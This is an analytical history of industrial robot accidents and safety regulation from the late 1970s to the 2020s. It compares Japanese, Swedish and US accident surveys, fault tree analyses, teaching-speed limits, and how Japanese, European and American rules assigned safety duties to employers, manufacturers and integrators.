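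Other factories had similar gaps. *Survey of robot safety in industry*, which covered 19 companies with more than 580 robots, found that only 20 per cent of the robots were completely enclosed and that 60 per cent had a limited barrier or none. In Sweden, observers recorded 24 dangerous situations in 14 days at eight workplaces. According to Jones, the robot came close to or touched a person in 18 of these, and the layout allowed or required the person to work in the robot's space. Some of the safety barriers stood within the robot's reach.

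People also misjudge a robot that has stopped. In laboratory experiments by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi, a robot dropped a part beneath its arm and paused, and participants rated the danger of picking the part up. They considered a pause of three or four seconds completely safe, however fast the arm moved. Nagamachi thought they were wrong and that someone should have switched the robot off. Helander and Karwan were cautious about this result because the participants were students, and real operators might have judged differently. If the result holds, many careless approaches to robots are foreseeable misuse, which designers have to allow for.

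### The source of the control-fault figure

The ILO Encyclopaedia does not name the Japanese investigations behind its figures. The best match is a study of 350 incidents by the Research Institute of Industrial Safety, which Sugimoto reported in 1985. According to Jones's summary, mechanical or electrical problems caused 81.6 per cent of the incidents and operator error caused 18.4 per cent, which fits the encyclopaedia's "less than 20%".

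If this is the source, the encyclopaedia has reported incidents as accidents. A robot that lurches in an empty cell counts as an incident, and whoever records it will put it down to a malfunction. When a worker slips into the cell and comes out unhurt, usually no one records it. Equipment faults will therefore make up a larger share of recorded incidents than of recorded injuries from the same factories.

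Robots of that period often failed. Kawaguchi and colleagues cited a 1981 survey by a Japanese engineering magazine in which electrical circuits were the most common source of trouble. In 28.7 per cent of the replies, the average time between failures was less than 100 hours. At one car factory, robots moved unexpectedly more than ten times a year. In one case, a robot started when its power came on, although its interlock conditions had not been met.

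A survey by Japan's labour ministry is a better guide to injuries. It covered 190 plants, which had about 4,340 robots in mid-1982, and found 11 accidents since 1978, two of them fatal. According to the ministry's descriptions, which Jones reproduces, the robot malfunctioned in four of the accidents. The descriptions of the other seven, including both deaths, mention no malfunction, and the arm moved while someone was within its reach. For example, one worker was cleaning nearby equipment with the power on, and another was servicing a robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the switch. The second case is probably the origin of an example that OSHA still gives its inspectors. Four out of 11 is far below 81.6 per cent, though 11 accidents at six plants are too few for a reliable percentage.

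The ministry's list gives 1978 as the year of the conveyor death, in which a robot crushed a man who had climbed up to remove a faulty part. That was before Robert Williams died in Michigan. The machine was a type of automatic loader that Japan classed as a robot, though some American engineers wanted to reserve the word for more advanced machines. The list dates the death at the shaving machine to 1981, which strengthens the case that the victim was Kenji Urada.

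The surveyed Japanese plants had six accidents in 1981, the worst year. That is one accident per 720 robots if the plants already had all 4,340 robots, or one per 360 if they had half as many. Sweden's rate was one per 45. Japanese robots are unlikely to have been eight or more times safer. The Swedish figures came from union branches, which may have heard of accidents that a survey of plants would miss. Japan's broad definition of a robot also added many simple machines to the total. Sugimoto put the number of robots in Japan at about 150,000, while the British Robot Association accepted a figure of 65,000.

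Official records could not show which rate was right. Kawaguchi and colleagues noted that Japanese accident reports had no category for robots, so robot accidents were counted with those caused by other powered machines. In *Industrial robot-related accidents in Finland*, Järvinen, Karwowski and colleagues (1992) described the same difficulty and thought a high percentage of accidents might have gone unrecorded. Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues later found 25 severe robot accidents in Finnish databases, which they reported in *Safety of interactive robotics*. *Safety issues related to industrial robots collaborating with humans*, another Finnish study, reported that simple causes common to the accidents were hard to find because robots did so many kinds of work.

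### Fault trees

Kawaguchi and colleagues had too few accidents for statistics, so they also used fault tree analysis, which starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of conditions that could produce it. AND gates and OR gates connect the conditions. An event above an AND gate happens only if every condition below the gate is met, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one is met.

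The researchers began with the manual work people do around a robot. JNIOSH's *Abstract of Technical Note (TN-82)* lists eight kinds: transporting and installing the robot, preparing it, programming it, testing it, starting it, working beside it during automatic operation, troubleshooting, and maintaining or adjusting it. For each kind, the researchers asked what could release enough energy to hurt someone, such as a moving arm, a part thrown from the gripper, a burst hose or a live wire. Then they drew a tree of the ways that could happen. This approach treats a person's presence near the robot as an ordinary part of production, so the tree has to include the reasons for it along with the other causes.

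One of the co-authors later drew a more general tree. Sato, in *Safety Assessment of Automated Production Systems Using Microelectronics (2nd Report)*, put three conditions under an AND gate for an accident in which an arm strikes someone: the arm moves, a person is in the danger zone, and the protection is inadequate. Backström (1996), in *Accident risk and safety protection in automated production*, arrived at practically the same three conditions from Swedish accident investigations. Applied to the conveyor death of 1978, a shortened version of Sato's tree looks like this:

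- **The arm crushes the worker** if all three of these happen (AND):
  - **The arm starts**, which requires both of these (AND):
    - the power is on
    - the robot receives a signal to move, because the worker trips a switch by lifting the part, or a control fault sends a false signal, or somebody presses the start button (OR)
  - **The worker is within reach**, because he has to clear a faulty part, or because he has gone there without needing to (OR)
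  - **Nothing protects him**, because nobody installed a suitable guard or sensor, or it failed, or somebody disabled it (OR)

In the actual accident, the power was on, the man was clearing a faulty part, and lifting it probably tripped the switch. The published descriptions don't explain why nothing protected him.

An investigator who follows the first branch can blame the worker for leaving the power on, or the designer of a cell in which lifting a part could start the arm. On the second branch, the blame can fall on the worker for climbing onto the conveyor, or on whoever let faulty parts keep arriving and expected people to remove them. On the third, it can fall on the integrator or the employer. All of these findings could be true at once, and the man would have lived if any one of the three main conditions had been absent, so the tree is no basis for calling one of them the cause. The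 early surveys still named a single cause. Jones suspected that Sugimoto had picked the major factor in each of the 18 cases and entered it as "the cause", although a malfunction, a person in the work area and a failed component could all be present in the same event.

A tree can also show how much each condition adds to the risk, if someone can estimate the probabilities. Probabilities under an AND gate multiply if the events are independent, and those under an OR gate roughly add up if they are small. Sato (1986) used this method in *Safety Assessment of Automated Production Systems Using Microelectronics (4th Report)* for an imaginary cell in which a robot serves a machine tool. About once every 100 hours, the robot drops a part and a worker goes in for 12 seconds to pick it up. He is supposed to stop the robot and wait until it has stopped moving. Sato assumed that he forgets to stop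 it 3 times in 1,000 and fails to wait just as often.

In 10,000 hours the worker goes in 100 times. Each time, the chance that he has made one of the two mistakes is about 0.006, so on average he makes 0.6 entries with the robot still live. The robot rests for about 171 seconds between movements, so it starts during roughly one 12-second visit in 15. Multiplying 0.6 by one-fifteenth gives 0.04 accidents per cell. Sato pointed out that 10,000 such cells would have nearly 400 accidents in that time, some of them fatal.

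By this calculation, every one of those accidents involves human error, because the worker always forgot something. Although the worker contributed most to the risk, Sato recommended changing the equipment by adding an automatic stop. If every sensor failure left the robot running, the cell would be more dangerous than before unless someone inspected the sensor at least every 50 hours. But if the sensor's failures nearly always stopped the robot, the automatic stop would be far safer than relying on the worker's memory.

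The numbers are less reliable than they look. The rate of 3 mistakes in 1,000 came from a reliability textbook, and nobody had measured it on robot operators. Jones thought the 1982 tree, which had no probabilities, could only illustrate how accidents happen, and doubted that anyone could calculate the risk of a system in which people and machines interact so often.

### Faults that came first

Two Swedish researchers, Backström and Döös, came closest to explaining why the surveys disagreed. They studied automation accidents, in which the injury comes from energy that a robot or other automatic machine controlled or should have controlled. They followed 21 plants for two years in *Absolute and Relative Frequencies of Automation Accidents at Different Kinds of Equipment* (1997), and used investigations of 76 accidents to describe how machine failures arise in *The Technical Genesis of Machine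 Failures Leading to Occupational Accidents* (1997).

The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Moving Parts of Machines* combines their results with those of similar studies. Technical problems led to 75 to 85 per cent of automation accidents, but a technical failure directly caused the injury in only about a tenth. In such a case, a machine might move although its controls were set to stop. Usually, a part had jammed or arrived crooked, and the operator went to straighten it. Once the part was in place, the machine received its normal signal to start and injured him.

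An investigator who asks how the trouble began will therefore attribute most of these accidents to technical faults, while one who asks what happened just before the injury will find a person reaching into a machine that then worked as designed. This difference could explain much of the conflict between "control fault" and "human error", but the early surveys lack the detail to test this case by case.

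The types of fault also differ from those in the earlier Japanese figures. Backström and Döös examined the technical problems in 28 accidents more closely and found mostly jammed, worn or defective components. Programming errors caused two of the problems and electromagnetic interference caused one. The difference may be because electronics had become more reliable since the early 1980s, or because the Japanese researchers used "control" more broadly.

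In 17 of the 28 accidents, the fault had existed for some time without being fixed. Some faults had been there since the equipment was installed, and others had come back after a repair. Only five had never appeared before. These findings are hard to fit into either side of the dispute. A worn sensor is a technical defect, but leaving it in place for months is a decision about maintenance, which the employer controls. A survey that divides causes between equipment and operator has no category for that decision.

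In 12 of one group of 75 accidents, somebody had disconnected or bypassed a safety device. The ILO Encyclopaedia attributes this largely to ambitious operators who would no longer put up with repeated stoppages or with the delay of following the correct procedure to clear them. It recommends removing the causes of the stoppages and designing safeguards that do not slow the work.

Who got hurt depended on how the plant divided the work. In one study of Swedish vehicle plants, operators had 15 automation accidents a year per 1,000 workers, and maintenance workers had six. Some other studies found maintenance workers at greater risk, partly because some companies did not allow operators to enter the machines, so maintenance workers cleared the jams.

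## The first robot safety rules and the duties they assigned, 1983 to 1999

Japan's labour ministry issued rules for industrial robots in 1983. An American standard followed in 1986 and a European law on machinery in 1989. All three were meant to keep people away from a running robot and to protect those who had to go near it, but they assigned the duties to different parties. Japan made employers responsible, while Europe chose manufacturers and anyone who assembled several machines into one. The American standard did not clearly name integrators among the responsible parties until 1999.

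### Japan's duties for employers

Japan's Ministry of Labour amended its general safety ordinance on 20 June 1983, and most of the changes took effect on 1 July. They applied to any machine with an arm that moves automatically according to data stored in the machine's memory. The official English text of the ministry's *Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health* (1972), which includes later amendments, assigns every duty in its section on robots to the employer.

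When a robot is running and could touch someone, the employer must put up a railing, an enclosure or something similar. Before anyone teaches the robot from within its reach, the employer must set rules for the procedure, the speed of the arm, the signals between workers, and emergencies. The person teaching the robot, or a supervisor, must be able to stop it at once, and the start switch must have a sign warning everyone else not to press it. The employer must also check the cables, arm, brakes and emergency stop each day before teaching begins. For repairs, cleaning and oiling, the employer must stop the robot, lock the start switch and put up a sign, unless workers can only do the job with the robot running.

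The ministry also classed teaching and inspection within the robot's reach as "dangerous or harmful work". *Safety Precautions*, a section of a robot manufacturer's manual that restates the ordinance, therefore allows only specially trained operators to teach the robot.

Several of these duties address problems seen in earlier accidents and near accidents. The sign on the switch addresses the kind of accident that killed the man who was explaining a welding robot to two colleagues when an operator pressed the start button. The training and the stop control address the problem at Akashi, where Kenji Urada's colleagues did not know how to stop the arm. The daily checks address the malfunctions during teaching and testing that accounted for six of the 18 Japanese near accidents.

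The ordinance covers accidents involving jams and faulty parts less well. Its article on repairs applies to work on the robot itself, but the man who climbed onto a conveyor in 1978 was removing a bad part, and the man who died at the shaving machine in 1981 was adjusting that machine. The relevant duty in both cases was the one on railings, which does not require a gate that stops the robot. The waist-high rails around the Michigan die-casting robot might well have met that duty.

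In *Labor Law*, a review of the legislation of 1983, the Japanese labour-law scholars Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito complained that the measures came "belatedly", after the spread of robots had already increased deaths and injuries. The ministry's own list of accidents supports this complaint, since it includes the conveyor death five years earlier. They also thought the rules were too weak. They wanted employers to stop normal operation whenever somebody taught or inspected a robot, except for a trial run, and wanted the rules to cover robots still under study.

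The robot articles assigned no duties to manufacturers. Kawasaki had both built the robot at Akashi and employed Urada, but the articles would have bound it only as his employer.

### How fast an arm may move during teaching

The ordinance required employers to set a speed for teaching but did not specify one. In 1985 the Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association recommended 14 centimetres per second, a figure from an experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues that Helander and Karwan describe. Eleven people, seven of them male students, pressed a pendant button that should have made a robot rise. The robot moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed "advance" by mistake, and they had to release the button to stop it.

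The people tested took an average of 0.53 seconds to release the button. To allow for slower people, the researchers added two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the times varied), which gave 1.42 seconds. An arm moving at 14 centimetres per second travels about 20 centimetres in that time. The researchers supposed that a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the robot, so nearly everyone who tried to stop the arm would do so before it reached them. Helander and Karwan print the unit for this distance as millimetres, but the argument works only if it is centimetres.

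The American committee and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) settled on a speed limit of 25 centimetres per second. Helander and Karwan called this limit "clearly arbitrary" and reported that members of an American robot-standards committee and of the US group advising ISO recognised this. The draft standard from Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, set a lower limit based on industry experience and foreign recommendations.

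| Limit | Speed (cm/s) | Distance travelled in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese recommendation, automatic setting | 14 | 20 cm |
| Underwriters Laboratories draft | 15 | 22 cm |
| American standard and ISO proposal | 25 | 36 cm |
| Japanese recommendation, upper limit | 50 | 71 cm |

At 25 centimetres per second, the arm would hit a person 30 centimetres away who reacted slowly. Someone with the average reaction time would stop it after it had moved about 13 centimetres, so the higher limit removes the safety margin only for people who react slowly.

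The Japanese recommendation set 14 centimetres per second only as a starting speed. The robot was supposed to slow to that speed when someone switched it to teach mode, but the worker could then choose another to suit the job, up to 50 centimetres per second. Helander and Karwan admitted "some perplexity" about what the recommendation required. The American limit was a maximum for every part of the robot, and manufacturers had to design the robot so that no single foreseeable malfunction could push an axis beyond it. ISO proposed measuring speed at the flange where the tool attaches, which would let the tip of a long tool move faster.

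There is also little evidence for the figure of 14. Eleven people, most of them students, are a poor sample of robot programmers. The standard deviation of their response times works out to about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average, so a few very slow responses may have strongly influenced the result. The calculation leaves out the distance the arm travels while braking.

People may also move closer to a slower arm. In another of Nagamachi's laboratory experiments, participants placed themselves at what they thought was the closest safe distance from an approaching arm. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14 centimetres per second. Even at the slower speed, the arm would cover that distance in less than a tenth of a second. If programmers behave the same way, no practical speed limit would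 give them time to react. However, the participants were again students, and Helander and Karwan wanted someone to observe real operators at work.

At one welding plant, programmers stood 25 to 50 centimetres from the nozzle when they corrected the position of a weld. They normally moved the robot at 0.7 centimetres per second while teaching it, far below any of the speed limits. Their one close call during programming came when the power failed and the arm suddenly moved downwards, which an ordinary speed setting does not prevent.

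Helander and Karwan proposed a more systematic way to choose a limit. The time the arm takes to reach a person is its distance from them divided by its speed. In that time, the person has to notice the movement, decide that it is dangerous and reach the stop button. The risk is the chance of doing this too late plus the chance of wrongly deciding that the movement is safe. They expected people to make that wrong decision more often when dangerous movements were rare, because people would then need stronger evidence before pressing the button. The Japanese experiment measured only reactions to a movement that people had recognised as wrong.

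They proposed experiments to fit this model, but the committees had already chosen their number.

### American guidance and the lockout rule

The Robotic Industries Association, a North American trade group, published the first American robot safety standard, R15.06, in 1986. It covered the construction, installation, safeguarding and testing of robots, and the training of the people who worked with them. Like the standard, OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987) was not a regulation. It told inspectors they could use the standard to evaluate a plant and added advice of its own.

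OSHA's list of ten typical accidents includes the die-casting death of 1984, and much of the agency's advice addresses what went wrong in it. OSHA accepts a low rail or chain only where the hazard is minimal and a proper guard is not feasible. A fence should keep people from getting through, over, under or around it, and the robot should restart only after someone closes the gate and presses a control outside. The installation should not leave places where the robot could crush a person against a fixed object, as the safety pole did. People should also be able to move every axis by hand without the robot's own power. That might have freed the operator much sooner, since his colleagues had failed to move the arm with the first teach pendant.

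The guidelines also describe what OSHA considered a new type of employee, the "corrective maintenance worker", who stays with the robot to adjust speeds, correct its grip and free jams. OSHA recognised that this person often has to be near the arm, yet the guidelines call for a lockout procedure only for preventive maintenance and repair. A worker who frees jams all day could easily regard that work as part of production.

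OSHA did not assign responsibility for most of the measures. One item begins "The robot is installed in accordance with the manufacturer's guidelines", without naming the installer. OSHA addressed the document to inspectors, employers and employees, and did not use the word "integrator" in it.

Unlike the robot standard, OSHA's 1989 lockout rule is binding on employers. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, an earlier version of the inspectors' chapter, recommends the standard but states that the lockout rule "must be followed" during servicing and maintenance. The rule addresses accidents like the one in which a colleague tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing a robot. It also goes further than the Japanese ordinance, which called for stopping the robot and locking its start switch, because it requires the power to be locked off. While the power is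 on, a robot waiting for a sensor signal can move without anyone touching the start switch.

The same chapter also describes maintenance with the robot in manual or teach mode, which needs power. An employer reading both passages had to decide which jobs called for which method, and a worker in a hurry might decide differently.

### Europe's duties for makers and assemblers

The European Community's *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (1989), known as the Machinery Directive, made manufacturers responsible for meeting a long list of safety requirements before selling a machine. For most machines, the manufacturer had to compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the EC mark, but no outside inspection was required. A government that found a marked machine dangerous when used as intended had to take it off the market or restrict it. A separate law later that year, *Council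 Directive 89/655/EEC* (1989), set out employers' duties for equipment used at work.

The Machinery Directive made the familiar ranking of safety measures legally binding, with design first, guards second and warnings last. It also required designers to consider both normal use and other "uses which could reasonably be expected", including foreseeable misuse.

The law covers machinery in general, but several of its requirements are directly relevant to the robot accidents of the previous decade. The operator must be able to make sure from the main control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must give a warning before it starts. This requirement would have helped the man who was showing the welding robot to his colleagues. Guards must not be easy to bypass, and a power failure must not cause the machine to start unexpectedly.

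The rule on restarting is harder to apply to a robot. After any stop, a machine may start again only when somebody deliberately operates a control. But the rule exempts restarts in the normal sequence of an automatic cycle, so it does not cover the "condition-waiting stop" that Kawaguchi and colleagues had warned about in 1982. Instead, the Directive requires guards that keep moving parts from starting while a person can reach them. If work requires switching off the guards, the machine must leave automatic mode, move only while someone holds a control, and not respond dangerously when someone touches a sensor. The conveyor death of 1978 probably began with a touched sensor.

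A company that sold a robot arm on its own could avoid many of these duties. If the arm could not function independently, the manufacturer could declare that it was meant to be built into other machinery, and governments had to allow its sale. The duties then fell on whoever completed the machine. The Directive treated several machines as one if they were arranged and controlled to work as a whole, as in a robot cell. It gave a manufacturer's obligations to anyone who assembled "machinery or parts thereof of various origins" or built a machine for their own use.

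The Directive thus gave integrators their own duties without using the word "integrator". It also covered employers that built their own cells. If the Michigan die-casting company had operated in Europe under this law, it would have had to meet a manufacturer's obligations as well as an employer's. Governments had to apply the Directive from the end of 1992. It became fully applicable only in 1995, according to a European Commission document reproduced as EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)899* (2001).

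Manufacturers could show that they had met the Directive's requirements by following a European standard that supported it. For robots, this was EN 775. Genorma's catalogue entry, *EN 775:1992* (1992), lists it under the Directive. DS's catalogue entry for the Danish edition, *Manipulating industrial robots* (1994), describes EN 775 as identical to ISO 10218 of 1992, the first international robot safety standard, apart from some stated alterations.

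ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992) offered only "guidance" on safety, and it treated the protection of people during programming, operation and repair as a supplementary purpose, "though equally important". Jeff Fryman, who directed standards development for the American association, recalled in *New 2012 Edition of ANSI/RIA R15.06 About to be Approved* (2012) that it covered the same topic as the American standard, R15.06, but had "hardly a similar set of requirements". According to the association's *New RIA Technical Report on Robot Safety*, a robot that met the ISO standard did not necessarily meet R15.06. This changed only with the ISO edition of 2006.

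### Integrators in the American standard

The association revised R15.06 in 1992. According to GlobalSpec's *Industrial Robots and Robot Systems*, the scope of that edition is a list of activities such as manufacture, installation and maintenance. OSHA's chapter, which is based on the 1992 edition, refers to a section of the standard for companies that make or rebuild robots and describes installation as a task for "the users". The chapter's glossary defines a robot system integrator, but the chapter has no separate section for integrators.

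The introduction to the 1999 edition of the Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* assigns responsibilities to "manufacturers, integrators, installers, and the user". This may partly have clarified existing duties, because another clause mentions the integrator's existing responsibility to comply with the 1992 edition. Still, European integrators had the legal duties of a manufacturer several years before the American standard, which was voluntary, named integrators this plainly.

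The new edition also let companies choose safeguards either by following a prescribed set of measures or by carrying out a risk assessment. Companies that chose the assessment rated each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often people were exposed to it and how easily they could avoid it. A table converted the ratings into a required level of protection. The companies then rated the hazards again with the safeguards in place and documented the result. After an accident, an investigator could use that record to see whether the designers had considered the task the victim was doing.

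The 1992 edition had allowed "attended continuous operation", in which a person could be close to a robot while it did production work at slow speed. The 1999 edition removed this but kept a more demanding exception for checking a new program, when a person may stand inside the safeguarded space while the arm runs at its full programmed speed. Because of that speed, the standard set special requirements for this task, including clearance around the robot.

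### Nineteen companies and the old cells

It is uncertain how closely American factories followed these rules. The best early evidence is *Survey of robot safety in industry* (1993), which found that the 19 companies it covered had fully enclosed only a fifth of their robots. It concluded that the companies conformed poorly to both OSHA's regulations and the American robot standard.

Counting only enclosed robots somewhat overstates the gap, since a fence was not the only acceptable safeguard. The most widely used active devices were light curtains, which stop the robot when someone breaks a beam, and pressure-sensitive floor mats, at 67 and 59 per cent. But the survey may also understate the gap, because two-thirds of the 55 companies sent the questionnaire did not answer, and those with the worst safeguards had the least reason to. The survey also did not compare injuries at well and poorly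 guarded robots, so it can't show how many accidents better compliance would have prevented.

A new edition of a standard does little for existing cells, so the 1999 committee set minimum requirements for them. American Machinist's *Revised rules for robot safety* explained that an existing cell had to meet the edition in force when it was installed, and that its automatic cycle had to be interrupted whenever anyone entered the robot's restricted space. The die-casting cell of 1984, with its 32-inch gap beside the gate, would have failed the second requirement. Existing cells also needed a proper emergency stop, and pendants used inside them had to meet further conditions.

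The committee was less clear about who should answer for safety once all this was in place. In its foreword, it describes safety as a joint effort by manufacturer, integrator and user, but also writes that "from a practical standpoint" the ultimate responsibility "lies with the person(s) themselves". This is hard to reconcile with a standard that assigns responsibilities to companies so carefully. However, the foreword is not part of the standard and creates no duty for workers.

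Manufacturers had 24 months from June 1999 to bring new robots up to the revised requirements. A robot overhauled to its original condition had to meet only the edition in force when it was made, so a robot made in 1993 could return to service years later under the 1992 rules.

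## What national records show about causes, 1992 to 2026

By 1999, Japan, Europe and the United States all had rules for keeping people away from moving robots. National records of deaths and injuries are fairly consistent about what people were doing when a robot hurt them, which was most often clearing a fault or doing other maintenance. It is much harder to learn from these records why the robot could move while someone was within its reach.

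### How the US census counts robot deaths

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, found them in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles with the states.

Bureau and state staff usually need at least two documents to confirm that a death was work-related, and they can send a questionnaire if information is missing. They condense the documents into a short narrative without brand names and assign the codes from that narrative.

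No code covered robots alone. Surgical robots, for example, shared a code with X-ray machines and other medical equipment. Layne therefore searched the narratives for words such as "robot", "cobot", "autonomous" and "driverless", and for "lifting arm" combined with terms such as "die cast" or "palletizer", then read each matching narrative to check that a robot was involved in the death. A death would count even if the robot did not kill the worker directly, for example if its arm knocked someone into another machine or if a worker fell from a height while maintaining it. A death would not count if the narrative mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's usual job.

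This method misses a death if the narrative doesn't mention the robot or uses another word for it, such as "manipulator", which was not a keyword. Layne thought 41 deaths was probably an undercount. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 narratives, so the other keywords added only five deaths.

### What the 41 narratives contain

Thirty-five of the dead were men. Thirty-two people died in manufacturing, including 12 at makers of transport equipment and six at makers of plastic and rubber products. At least 29 worked for employers with more than 100 employees. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each, which Layne attributed largely to their car industries.

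Stationary robots were involved in 34 cases (83 per cent) and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases (78 per cent), a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Maintenance of the robot appears in 24 of the narratives, and the kind of maintenance in 17. In 12 of those 17, the job was unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, the same short interruptions that the early surveys found.

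The figures for maintenance and for contact with a moving robot are lower bounds, because Layne could count only what the narratives recorded. A man who died while clearing a jam is among the 41 deaths, but he is not among the 24 maintenance deaths if his narrative leaves out the jam. The undercount is probably large. From 1992 to 2004, only 10 of 19 narratives gave the type of robot and eight mentioned maintenance. From 2005 to 2017, 20 of 22 gave the type and 16 mentioned maintenance. Maintenance may have become a more common setting for deaths, but the narratives also became more detailed, especially after the census expanded the space for them in 2011. The later maintenance share, 73 per cent, is therefore probably the better estimate for the whole period. The undercount does not affect the split between stationary and mobile robots, because Layne classified all 41 cases.

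The Bureau's codes alone would have given an even lower figure. Only 11 of the deaths have the code for being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. Another 14 people were caught in running machinery in circumstances that the codes do not specify. The gap between 11 and 24 exists partly because the maintenance code excludes people whom a machine struck or ran over, but the rest of the gap suggests that coding loses information that the narratives contain.

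Information about guarding is the biggest gap in the narratives. Only 10 of the 41 mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. The other 31 robots may have had complete fences, broken fences or none. Layne concluded that employers can best prevent such deaths by making people comply with guarded areas and insisting on full lockout during non-routine work. The advice is sound, but it doesn't follow from the narratives, which can't show whether people ignored good guards more often than employers failed to provide them.

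### Why NIOSH once announced 61 deaths

When NIOSH opened its Center for Occupational Robotics Research in October 2017, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). Layne found 20 fewer deaths over a period two years longer. NIOSH now uses Layne's figure, and Layne does not discuss the higher one.

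The two counts most likely differ because they used different definitions. Layne excluded deaths if the narrative did not confirm that a robot was involved. A looser search would also have included deaths involving other automatic machines and deaths where the narrative mentioned a robot only in passing. But NIOSH has not publicly reconciled the two counts, so some of the deaths missing from Layne's count may have involved robots but had narratives too poor to confirm it.

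OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them fatal. One of the nine has the heading "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes", and another death happened while someone was lubricating machine rollers. Only three of the nine headings mention a robot. The other six may still be robot accidents, but an analyst has to read each summary to decide.

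Three estimates of annual US robot deaths are all small, but the highest is about two and a half times the lowest. In Davison's *How Does the Accident in Germany Affect Industrial Robot Safety?*, the standards director of the American robot association cited OSHA statistics that put the deaths at about one a year. Layne's count works out to 1.6 a year and NIOSH's earlier count to 2.5.

When NIOSH announced the 61 deaths, it expected the number to rise as companies bought more robots. Layne found no clear rise. There were nine deaths from 1998 to 2002, nine from 2003 to 2007, seven from 2008 to 2012, and nine from 2013 to 2017.

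### Amputations, hospital stays and compensation claims

American employers must report to OSHA any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or admission to hospital. Sanders, Şener and Chen used these reports to identify 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024). Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet.

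Sanders and colleagues also analysed the narratives for patterns in the workers' tasks, the events that set off the accidents and the contributing factors. They concluded that robots need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A sensor at the gate may stop the robot when somebody walks into the cell, but it won't detect a finger in the gripper. They also asked for more structured and detailed narratives.

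These 77 accidents are a small and uneven sample. According to OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports*, the public data leave out deaths and most injuries in states that enforce their own safety rules, and cover only about half of US workers. Michigan is one of those states, so the data omit most of its severe robot injuries, even though it is tied for the most robot deaths of any state. OSHA also warns that employers may under-report. Employers reported nearly 20,000 hospital stays and amputations in 2022 and 2023, close to 10,000 a year. Robot accidents, at about ten a year, account for roughly one report in a thousand.

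Compensation claims cover milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) began with 2,399 claims that matched their keywords. Three reviewers read each one, and the team kept 1,076. In 85 per cent of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

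"Robot-related" has a broad meaning in this study. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58 per cent of the injuries, including 165 in which the person struck something rather than being struck. Another 21 per cent of the claims involved overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts, and 11 per cent were falls, slips and trips. In 202 claims the robot had no power. The total of 1,076 therefore covers injuries to people working on or near robots, and robots caused far fewer injuries than that.

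The researchers coded 76 per cent of the claims as collaborative, but they counted assembly, material handling, inspection and welding as collaborative applications, and conventional robots have done such work for decades. The figure therefore doesn't show that fenceless robots caused most of the injuries. The claims are no more informative about guarding than the death census. In 55 per cent of them, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33 per cent they could not tell whether it had power.

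The number of claims fell by 51 per cent over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggested that newer safety standards had helped. This is plausible, but they lacked reliable employee counts and so could not calculate rates. Fewer factory jobs or a change in which employers used the state insurance fund could also have reduced claims. Most very large employers insure themselves and are missing from the data. This may be why the claims include only one death, since most robot deaths in the national census occurred at large employers.

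Temporary-help agencies employed 114 of the injured, 98 of whom were working in manufacturing. The researchers pointed out that temporary workers often don't know the workplace and receive too little safety training. The count doesn't show that they faced a higher risk, because nobody knows how many temporary workers worked around robots.

### Clearing faults in Japan, Germany and Korea

Japan's death records give more detail about what workers were doing when they died. *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines* (Hoshi and Sugimoto, 2015) used labour ministry data to count 23 deaths from industrial robots from 2000 to 2009. Eighteen people died while troubleshooting live machines, three while maintaining robots or nearby equipment, and two during normal operation. Layne would have counted much of the troubleshooting as maintenance, so the Japanese and American figures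 are more similar than they appear.

In a typical problem described by Hoshi and Sugimoto, the robot fails to sense that a part is slightly out of place, and its hand catches on the part and stops. A worker then has to go in and straighten the part. Hoshi and Sugimoto put much of the blame on production lines whose designers assumed that nobody would need to enter. Workers on these lines squeeze through in awkward postures or cross the work envelope. The person at the control panel may be unable to see them, and they have nowhere to take refuge if the robot moves.

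Hoshi and Sugimoto wrote that workplaces did not follow the rule in Japan's safety ordinance on stopping machines before adjustment or cleaning, and that lockout had not become common. In a group lockout, each person who enters puts a lock on the start switch, and the machine can't run until the last person comes out and removes theirs. They thought the probable reason plants disliked it was that one slow worker or lost key could hold up the whole line.

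A worker may also misread the robot's status lamp. In a 2011 survey that Hoshi and Sugimoto cite, 46 per cent of robot manufacturers and 29 per cent of users had not specified what the lamp colours meant. About 9 per cent of users specified red, yellow or orange for automatic operation, although international standards reserve red for emergencies. The survey helps explain how a worker could think a robot was safe when it was only waiting, but nothing shows that a lamp misled any of the 23 people who died.

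In 2012, Japanese researchers Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues proposed giving some of the responsibility to the companies that designed the equipment. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, they compared the ordinance with Japan's industrial standards and found that the two differed on technical protective measures. They proposed requiring the manufacturer or integrator to provide information about residual risk, the risk that remains after the designers have taken protective measures. They also wanted the ordinance to agree with the standards and to change as robots developed.

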